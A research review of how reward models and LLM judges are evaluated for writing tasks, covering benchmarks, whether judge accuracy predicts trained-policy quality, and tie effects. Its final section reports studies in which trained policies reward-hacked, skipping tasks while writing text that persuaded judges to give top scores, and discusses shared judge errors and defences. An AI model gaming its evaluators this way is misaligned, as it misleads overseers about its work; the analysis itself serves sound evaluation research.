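DeepSeek-R1 wrote five answers to each prompt. For the first answer it saw all five requirements, and for the others Ren and colleagues randomly deleted one, two, three or four. The correct ranking follows the number of requirements that DeepSeek-R1 saw. A reward model then ranks the five answers against the full prompt, and the benchmark compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau multiplied by 100:

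| Source of the ranking | Correlation | All five answers in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4% |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B reward model | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 32.9% |

A correlation of 95.7 means that the annotators put about 98% of pairs in the right order. When they got a ranking wrong, they had usually swapped just two answers. The 7B reward model and the 72B judge each ordered about 97% of pairs correctly, but the one with the higher correlation produced fewer perfect rankings. With 550 prompts, the top three are too close to separate by their share of perfect rankings.

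Labels made this way could be wrong if DeepSeek-R1 ignored a requirement it saw or happened to meet one it didn't see. The human result shows that this rarely affected the order.

Ren and colleagues go further and say the result shows that their evaluation is highly consistent with human judgements. But the three annotators were told to rank answers by how many requirements they met, ahead of fluency, coherence and helpfulness. Their ranking therefore shows that people can count met requirements when asked to, but not which answer they would rather read.

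The 7B reward model had a similar advantage. Ren and colleagues trained it on pairs in which one answer came from the full prompt and the other from a prompt with deleted requirements. WEval tests the same distinction, whereas the Skywork models were trained on more general preferences. When the group rebuilt the benchmark with answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reward model still scored 92.5 and 91.2, so its performance didn't depend only on patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1's answers.

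Labels made by construction are good for testing whether a reward model detects a particular fault. The planted-error test does this for false statements, and WEval does it for missed requirements. If a reward model fails, the cause is fairly clear, and the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. WQRM would probably do badly on WEval because its input doesn't include the prompt, and a developer could test this without hiring readers.

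Researchers can't use such labels to measure how much weight a reward model gives to one quality against another. In WEval, the same model writes all five answers to a prompt, so they're likely to be similar in fluency and style. The benchmark has no comparison between a dull story that meets all five requirements and a moving one that misses the word limit. Many readers would choose the moving story, but a reward model trained to count requirements would choose the dull one. Adding requirements could even make a text worse, since a story that must include a rhetorical question and two metaphors may read like an exercise.

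## Whether the more accurate reward model trains the better policy

A benchmark score helps a developer choose a reward model only if higher-scoring models train better policies. Testing this requires a full training run for each reward model and an evaluation of each resulting policy, so few benchmarks include such a test. In the tests that have been run, accuracy distinguished bad reward models from decent ones but often didn't identify the best of the decent ones.

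### A less accurate reward and a better writer

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models for Chinese writing tasks, both built at Alibaba. One is a conventional scalar reward model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them on writing. The other is a generative model that reads two texts at a time, writes criteria to suit the prompt, criticises both texts, and then scores each from 0 to 10.

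The pairwise model first learned to imitate about 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from pairs where Claude had preferred the right text in both presentation orders. GRPO then rewarded it for giving the preferred text the higher score, with a smaller reward if the lead was under two points. The group used the scalar model to help select its training data of about 10,000 writing pairs, keeping those in which the scalar model gave the preferred text a high score and a clear lead.

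The scalar scores went through ordinary GRPO. For the pairwise model, the group devised a variant called bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO):

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, say 16.
2. One of them, picked at random, becomes the reference.
3. The reward model compares the others with the reference. An answer that scores higher gets an advantage of +1, and every other answer gets −1.
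4. Training skips the prompt if the results are too lopsided.

This takes 15 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. If the reward model ranks the 16 answers consistently, step 4 applies whenever the reference is one of the four best or three worst.

| | Scalar reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of the reward model* | | |
| In-house cultural and creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
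| In-house everyday writing | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| RewardBench | 92.9% | 87.4% |
| M-RewardBench, Chinese part | 89.4% | 86.1% |
| *Score of the policy, trained from a raw base model* | | |
| In-house writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| WritingBench | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| *Score of the policy, trained from a fine-tuned model* | | |
| In-house writing test | 3.69 | 3.93 |
| WritingBench | 8.77 | 8.68 |

The scalar model was more accurate on all four reward benchmarks, but the pairwise model trained the better writing policy, according to the group's own test. Two policies were trained on the pairwise reward, Writing-Zero from the base model and Writing-R1 from the fine-tuned model.

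WritingBench gives the opposite result, scoring the scalar-trained policy higher whether training started from the base model or the fine-tuned one. Jia and colleagues discount the base-model result because that policy had begun to produce largely unreadable text, and WritingBench still gave it the highest score of any model they tested. That is a good reason to distrust WritingBench, but they report no such breakdown in the scalar-trained policy that started from the fine-tuned model.

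Their case therefore rests on the in-house test and a human vote. The in-house scores come from another reward model, which they trained on preferences between answers to the same 211 prompts used in the test. They describe its correlation with human judgement as strong but don't give a figure. The policies' answers offer some support. In the average answer from the base-model policy trained on the scalar reward, 22% of the text explained how well the answer met the request, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero. The scalar-reward policy's answers were also 45% longer.

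Human raters compared only the two policies that started from the fine-tuned model, on 166 prompts. They preferred Writing-R1 28 times and the scalar-trained policy 18 times, and called the other 120 pairs equal. Writing-R1 therefore won 61% of the 46 comparisons that were not ties. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Writing-R1 is better. If the true preference were 61%, a study would need about 160 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or nearly 600 prompts at this rate of ties.

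The vote on whether training helped at all was much clearer. People preferred Writing-R1 to its starting point 47 times and preferred the starting point 13 times. The paper reports no human comparison for Writing-Zero, which shows the larger gain over its scalar-trained counterpart.

The result also can't be attributed to the reward model alone, because the training algorithm changed with it. BRPO uses only whether an answer beats the reference. If a reward model greatly overrates one long answer, that answer gets the same +1 as any other winner, whereas under GRPO it would get a much larger advantage. Training with the scalar model under BRPO would have separated the two effects. Still, a deficit of seven or eight points in accuracy did not lead to visibly worse writing.

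### Accuracy as a predictor across many reward models

An older experiment covers more reward models and has far more human votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked it by training nine policies and having the public judge them.

Every policy began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine reward models scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, and one from a random position in its ranking became the rejected answer. The group then trained one policy on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The nine runs differed only in the reward model.

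Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three untrained models over six days in September 2024. The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to the best winning about 56% of votes against the worst. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced no improvement.

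Frick and colleagues asked which of 12 measures best predicted these ratings. Seven of the measures compared the reward models with 16,038 earlier human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other five used questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. They found that:

- Plain pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor.
- Rank correlation with people's ordering of 20 chatbots was nearly useless.
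- A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category of prompts predicted the ratings better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.
- Accuracy on checkable questions predicted less well. InternLM2-20B-Reward beat its 7-billion-parameter relative on it, 63% to 60%, but the smaller model trained the better policy, 1204 to 1173.
- Among these nine models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

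They report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ratings, but with only nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 estimate is probably also somewhat too high, because they compared many combinations of measure and category on the same nine results. The negative result for RewardBench should be treated with similar caution, because they picked reward models that already did well on it, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation unstable.

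Two features of the design favoured the more accurate reward models. The benchmark's votes and the final votes came from the same website, so a reward model that had learned that audience's tastes would do well on both. And under this form of DPO, each reward model scored only answers that the Llama model generated before DPO training. The reward models therefore never scored unfamiliar text that the policy had drifted into during training, and Gao and colleagues attributed most of the over-optimisation they saw to such drift. Frick and colleagues warn that methods which keep generating new answers may need different qualities in a reward model.

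Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested both kinds of use. For best-of-n, they had one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's selected answers correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2.

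That is a strong result, but the reward models ranged widely in quality, and a ranking is easier to predict when it includes some very poor models. It also helps that the benchmark resembles the task, since most RewardBench 2 items are small best-of-n tests.

RewardBench 2 used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO descends. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. RewardBench 2 scores were useful for identifying the worst reward models, but above that level, differences in score hardly mattered. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO on the same preference data.

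Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this plateau. They came from a different chain of fine-tuned models than the policy did. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same Llama base model, but reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the Tulu policy poorly. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked one of them, because the best 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 72.8, while the best one built on the Tulu policy's own starting point scored 68.2.

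Performance also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. The lineage effect remained under a second setting of the PPO penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the high-scoring model. They don't establish why lineage matters. Lineage could have affected the results in *Writing-Zero*, where the pairwise reward model and the Writing-Zero policy both started from Qwen3-32B-Base.

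The training tests mostly have checkable answers and measure skills such as arithmetic, which a better reward for prose might not improve. It is therefore unclear how well the plateau applies to stories or reports.

### Small differences and ties

Razin and colleagues (2025) found that how well a reward model trains a policy depends on the variance of its scores as well as its accuracy. If a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, the policy learns slowly, even if the scores rank the answers correctly.

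A policy with only two possible answers shows why. Suppose it writes the better answer with probability p, and the reward model scores the two answers r₁ and r₂. The policy's average reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂. Training adjusts the policy's internal preference for the better answer (its log-odds), and the average reward rises with that preference at the rate

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

If p is 0.5, a reward model that scores the answers 0.9 and 0.1 gives a rate of 0.2, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 gives 0.005. Both rank the pair correctly, so they are equally accurate, but the first changes the policy 40 times as fast. The rate also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. A benchmark built from a fixed set of answers can't measure this because it doesn't include the policy.

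GRPO rescales the scores, so it would treat the two reward models in this example alike, but rescaling can't separate answers with exactly the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these ties in two ways. The tie rate is the average share of pairs within a group of answers that have the same reward. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

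In their example, eight answers have rewards of 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied, so the tie rate is 53.6%, but the rewards are not all equal. GRPO would give the six top answers an advantage of 0.47 each and the worst answer −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but does not learn which of the six top answers is best.

### Judgement quality and policy gains in medicine and science

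Zhang and colleagues used these measures to test whether better judgements lead to better policies. Their tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the weighted rubric score became the reward. They trained two small policies with GRPO, using eight answers per question. The two judges were the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B.

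They then varied how the judge worked and measured the quality of its judgements and of the trained policies. To measure judgement quality, they compared the judge's verdicts on answers collected during training with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. To measure policy quality, they used GPT-OSS-120B as a judge to grade the trained policies on two test sets per subject.

| Change to the judge's procedure | Accuracy | Tie rate | Trained policy |
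|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, 3B judge | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Lower in 4 of 4 | Better in 3 of 8 tests |
| The same change, 20B judge | Lower in 4 of 4 | Lower in 4 of 4 | Better in 7 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 | Better in 6 of 16 |
| Verdict before the written critique instead of after it | Best of three procedures in 5 of 8 | Higher in 6 of 8 | Better in 12 of 16 |

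(The third procedure in the last row gave a verdict with no critique.)

Judge accuracy and policy quality moved in opposite directions most clearly when the judges switched from true-or-false verdicts to marks out of 10. The 20B judge became less accurate in every setting, yet the policies trained with it improved on seven of eight tests. The 3B judge became more accurate in most settings, but its policies got worse on five of eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overall advantage of marks to their finer distinctions between answers.

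However, the accuracy comparison behind this is shaky because the two figures measure different things. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a numerical mark can earn partial credit. A mark of 7 earns 90% credit if the stronger models averaged 8, and a judge that gave everything a 5 would always earn at least half credit. A small difference between the two accuracy figures may therefore mean little.

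Tie rates don't fully explain the differences between policies either. When the 3B judge gave its verdict before its critique, its tie rate rose in all four settings, but its policies improved on all eight tests. In one medical run where the 20B judge gave only a verdict, 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 6% when it wrote a critique first. Losing those groups apparently did not make the policy worse, as the two policies scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on one test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other.

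Most of the differences between policies in this study are small. Having the 20B judge give marks out of 10 raised the policy's average test score by about 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and scores often varied by nearly that much between repeated runs. However, replacing the 3B judge with the 20B judge under the standard procedure improved the policy on seven of eight tests. A considerably better judge therefore seems to train a better policy, although the more accurate of two variants of the same judge does not reliably do so.

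The study also uses GPT-OSS models throughout. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final policies and was one of the three models used to produce the accuracy labels, and the 20B judge is a smaller model from the same family. No people rated the answers or the judgements, so the study shows how well one set of models predicts how training will change the grades another model gives.

Its accuracy figures come from answers the policies wrote during training, which is an advantage over the benchmarks. If the mismatch is real, unfamiliar text can't be the only reason accurate judges sometimes train worse policies.

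Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection, which requires no training. Two judges each chose from 4 to 40 answers generated by a fixed policy, and their choices beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. As in RewardBench 2, a reward was more dependable for choosing among existing answers than for training.

### More accurate judges of stories, lower-rated policies

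Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found an even clearer reversal for fiction, although it depends on a learned judge. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on LitBench's votes to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out pairs of human-written stories. It then relabeled about 21,800 pairs, which they used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

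Each size had an answer-only judge, trained with supervised fine-tuning to name the better story immediately, and a thinking judge, trained with GRPO to write out its reasoning first. On human-written stories, the thinking judge matched the gold judge's labels more often than the answer-only judge did at every size. The 4-billion-parameter thinking judge matched 83.2% of the labels, up from 60.0% before training.

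The group then used each judge to train policies with online DPO. At every step, the current policy generates two new stories for each prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the policy trains on the pairs with a clear winner. The stories the judge rates therefore change as the policy changes. The group then used the gold judge to compare stories from different points in training and converted the results into Elo ratings, the same kind of scale Chatbot Arena uses.

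| Policy size | Judge size | Peak rating with answer-only judge minus peak with thinking judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges were less accurate, but they trained the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight settings, and their average lead over all eight was 126 points. At that gap, the gold judge would prefer the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because they reflect only the set of comparisons the gold judge made, and each setting had one training run per judge.

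Training the same judge for longer could also produce a worse policy. The group saved a 4B thinking judge at several points as its accuracy on human stories rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final version did. In another run, a thinking judge's rating of the policy trained on it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Gao and colleagues mapped this kind of over-optimisation.

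Raychev and colleagues distinguish how often a judge agrees with the gold judge on human stories from how often it agrees on the stories a policy writes during training. A judge could match the gold judge on 83% of Reddit stories and on a much smaller share of the policy's. They couldn't measure agreement on the policy's stories because their saved records don't identify which stories each verdict was about. It is therefore still a hypothesis that thinking judges fail more on the policy's stories.

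They also show that even equal error rates needn't have equal effects. Let m measure how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred story and away from the other one. The DPO loss for a correctly labelled pair is −log σ(βm), where β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. If the judge gets the pair wrong, the loss becomes −log σ(−βm). The difference between the two gradients is

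β × (gradient of m).

A mistake therefore harms training more on a pair where m is sensitive to changes in the policy. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs have the same accuracy, but they can push a policy in quite different directions depending on which pairs they get wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt that the answer-only judges trained policies to write better stories. The gold judge is itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share their quirks. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't detect this repetition across prompts, but a human reader would notice it after a few stories.

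When a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the peak stories of the two types of policy, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 pairs, nearly an even split. The study is good evidence that accuracy on human stories doesn't predict how the gold judge will rate the resulting policy. But no people rated the policies' stories, so the study doesn't show whether readers would prefer the same policies as the gold judge, and the check with Qwen3-235B gives no reason to assume they would.

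### When to rely on accuracy

Large differences in accuracy help predict which reward model will train the better policy. When Raychev and colleagues trained their 4B thinking judge from 60% to 83% accuracy, the best policy it produced rose from 542 to 803 on the gold scale. Malik and colleagues' weakest reward models also trained the weakest policies. A developer can safely use a benchmark to reject reward models that score near chance, if the benchmark's labels reflect the intended readers' preferences.

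Accuracy is also a good guide when the reward model will only choose among answers from a fixed policy, as in best-of-n with a modest n or the kind of DPO that Frick and colleagues used. The developer can then test the reward model on the same kind of answers it will score in use.

Benchmark accuracy becomes an unreliable guide to which reward model will train the better policy when the candidates are all decent and differ in other ways. In these studies, a lead of a few points on fixed answers mattered less than the reward model's lineage, its output format, or the algorithm that used its scores. The longer a policy trains on fresh answers, the less a score from before training predicts the result. A benchmark is best used to narrow the field to a few reward models. The developer can then train a policy briefly on each and have people compare the results, with enough comparisons to get a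 clearer result than the 28-to-18 vote.

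## Judges with high agreement that still trained models to deceive them

Raychev and colleagues relied on a gold judge to rate their policies' stories, without human ratings for comparison. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and Yale, show the risk of doing this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained policies on several judges that agreed closely with a gold judge. Some of the policies received poor ratings from the gold judge. One received excellent ratings, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text that persuaded judges to score it highly.

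### Three ways to copy a gold judge

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. The answers came from a public collection of preference data and were written by various language models. Because the judge is open, Liu and colleagues could also collect its reasoning and train on it.

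Smaller judges, all Qwen3 models, then learned to reproduce the gold judge's scores:

- Judges without reasoning learned to output the score directly.
- Distilled judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained further with GRPO.
- Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone skipped the imitation and went straight to GRPO.

If the gold judge gave an answer s and the smaller judge gave it ŝ, the GRPO reward was

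reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81.

An exact match earned 1, a miss of three points earned 0.89, and an invalid response earned −1. For the distilled judges, this stage mostly fixed the format, cutting malformed responses from 5–10% to under 1%. Most of their ability to judge quality must therefore have come from imitating the gold judge.

The policies started from small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) and trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges hadn't seen. The reward was the judge's expected score, to avoid ties. For example, a judge that put 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8 would give a reward of 7.4. The gold judge then scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts at different points in training.

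The same model supplied the labels and the final ratings, so a difference in preferences between labeller and evaluator can't explain a policy's poor ratings.

### Agreement and outcome

Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 answers from the same collection as the training data:

| Judge used in training | Alpha with the gold judge | Gold judge's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
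| 8B, distilled | 0.893 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reinforcement learning alone | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from shorter reasoning | 0.860 | Mixed, lower on average than with full reasoning |
| 4B, distilled | 0.859 | High |
| 4B, reinforcement learning alone | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from very short reasoning | 0.799 | Severe reward hacking |

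By this measure, all of these judges except the last are close copies of the gold judge.

Alpha didn't predict which judges would train policies that the gold judge rated highly. The judge with the highest alpha led to reward hacking. The 4B distilled judge produced highly rated policies, though its alpha was slightly lower than that of three judges that did not. With 738 answers, the margin of error is roughly 0.02, so the 4B distilled judge and the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone are effectively tied on alpha, even though their policies ended up at opposite ends of the gold judge's scale.

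Policies trained on judges without reasoning showed the usual over-optimisation. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold ratings fell. With a larger judge, gold ratings peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

With the 4B and 8B distilled judges, the gold ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, but the policies trained on a 1.7B reasoning judge eventually got worse. Reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed when they compared answers in pairs. The judge without reasoning matched the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and led to reward hacking, while the reasoning judge matched it on 94.8% and produced a highly rated policy. Training with pairwise judges took about six times as long.

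A developer who had only these ratings would conclude that distilled reasoning judges solve the problem.

### What the highly rated policy wrote

Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4B distilled judge. The policy consistently avoided the task and wrote text that made judges accept the avoidance as the right response. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words about habits to change in order to become successful, and the policy didn't write them. The gold judge gave the answer 9 out of 9, and its reasoning included a statement that the answer contained nothing adversarial.

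This is deception only in its effect on the judge. Nothing in the study suggests that the policy intended to mislead anyone.

The inspection wasn't a formal human evaluation, but that hardly matters for this policy, because even an untrained reader can see that an essay is missing. If 100 randomly chosen answers all used the strategy, then very likely more than 97% of the policy's answers would use it. The lack of human ratings matters more for the other results, because gold ratings also rose for policies that started from the two Qwen models and for the Llama policy before its sudden improvement. Some of those gains may be real, but only human ratings could show how much.

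The strategy also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark, has GPT-4.1 compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. These are the scores of two Llama-3.1-8B policies, with and without the benchmark's correction for style, such as length and formatting:

| Judge used in training | Creative writing | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
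|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B distilled, pointwise | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| 8B distilled, pairwise | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |

With the correction, the pointwise judge's policy scored above Gemini 2.5 on creative writing (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Both models are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The pairwise judge's policy used a related strategy and did almost as well on the hard prompts, which include software and math problems.

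Arena-Hard differs from the training set-up in its judge, its prompts and, for the first policy, its scoring format, so the strategy didn't depend on one judge prompt. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so a judge from another developer would have been a stronger test. The policies that started from the Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the starting model but didn't test why.

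The answers were also fairly short for long-form outputs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words. The study therefore doesn't show how often a policy would find such a strategy when writing ten-page reports.

### Why the agreement figures missed it

The 738 test answers were ordinary attempts to do what a user had asked. If one such answer in 10,000 contained text that fools the judge, the test set would have about a 7% chance of containing even one example, and the judge's alpha would look the same whether it scored that kind of text 0 or 9. But if a very rare kind of answer scores well, GRPO can make it the usual kind, and then the judge's score on that kind of text is almost all that matters.

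Measuring agreement again on the trained policy's answers wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the 4B judge and the gold judge both gave those answers high scores. Alpha might have been low, since it needs some variation in the scores, but a developer could easily take uniformly high scores as a sign of a uniformly good policy. A check on the trained policy works only if the evaluator doesn't fail on the same texts as the reward model. Here, a person would have learned more from reading five answers than from the gold judge's 1,000 scores.

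Distillation may explain why the gold judge failed too. A judge trained only on the gold judge's scores will make mistakes that the gold judge doesn't, so when a policy exploits them, the gold judge's ratings fall. A judge that also learns the gold judge's reasoning may pick up its weaknesses, so text that exploits them is more likely to fool the gold judge as well. If this is right, both kinds of judge led to reward hacking, but the gold judge could detect it only in policies trained with the score-only judge.

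Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to train policies that the gold judge rates highly. This holds in their results, but it isn't a reason to think the policies are better.

This explanation would also account for an apparent conflict with Raychev and colleagues, who found that policies trained with thinking judges were rated lower than those trained with answer-only judges. Their gold judge answered without reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b reasons first. In both studies, the highest gold ratings mostly went to policies whose training judge worked the same way as the gold judge. Two studies with different tasks and training methods can't establish a rule, but a developer should be suspicious when the training judge and the final judge are closely related.

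### Errors that judges share

Judges from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, even on texts that no policy has optimised. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each judge was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

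For two judges that are each wrong with probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs (p = 0.08), they are both wrong on 0.6% of pairs when their errors are independent and on 4.8% when their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.56. In the correlated case, when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, so comparing their verdicts is of little use for catching errors.

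Some of this correlation could come from faulty labels. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, all three would appear to make the same mistakes on those pairs, and the correlation would be about 0.48. This problem is worse when the judges are more accurate, because wrong labels then account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Faulty labels are less likely to explain the shared errors in Kohli's (2026) *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which labeled each item with the majority view of 100 people. The tasks were short, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families all got the same 51 of 1,000 items wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the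 nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

Training can make shared errors more common. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. It then trained on those verdicts with DPO. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. (The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low on purpose.) Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more of its wrong answers:

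| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

The Llama and Gemma results fill a gap left by Liu and colleagues, who tested only OpenAI judges after training. Transfer varied a lot, and Llama was much less affected than Gemma. Requiring the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer still let through 55% of wrong answers.

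Zhou could measure this because each problem had a known answer. No one seems to have directly replicated the Meta and Yale result on long-form text, where a rise in acceptance could also mean that the writing had improved.

### What agreement can still predict

Later work on mathematics helps explain why a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its failures. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, taught policies to produce certain worthless answers occasionally, then trained them with GRPO using rewards from judges that accepted some of those answers. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict which kinds of worthless answer would become dominant. In one comparison, policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often.

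Multiplying how often the policy produced each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it gave a better predictor. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy writes and the judge rewards. In all 12 main runs where any kind took over, the first to do so was the one with the highest product. A developer can estimate both rates before training, but only for weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. The strategy that Liu and colleagues found took hundreds of training steps to become common.

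*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives some evidence for checking a judge's accuracy. Across 12 pairings of a small policy with a judge, judges that were better before training at telling the policies' right answers from wrong ones were fooled less by the end (Spearman correlation −0.69, with a wide uncertainty interval of −0.94 to −0.14). But the initial check used the policies' own answers, and the judges varied far more in quality than most of those in the alpha table, so it was more likely to be informative.

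Even the better judges weren't good rewards. They accepted more answers as training went on, but no pairing improved average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, which is within the noise. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points.

### Attempts at repair

Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge without reasoning, using four strengths of a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting policy. All four still led to reward hacking. They don't report the same test for the distilled judges, so it's unclear whether a strong penalty would have kept the policy from finding its deceptive strategy.

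They also tried to make the gold judge recognise the strategy. Its original prompt marked where the answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor. The group had added these rules after seeing such text in early experiments. They then changed the prompt's format, content and structure, and added rules aimed at this particular strategy, including in the system message. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with this sort of manipulation in mind, but it still failed to detect the strategy. The group suggests training judges on adversarial examples, updating prompts and rubrics as policies change, and combining several judges, but did not test these ideas.

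Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before it assesses the policy's works well as a defence in mathematics. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. In a separate training run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

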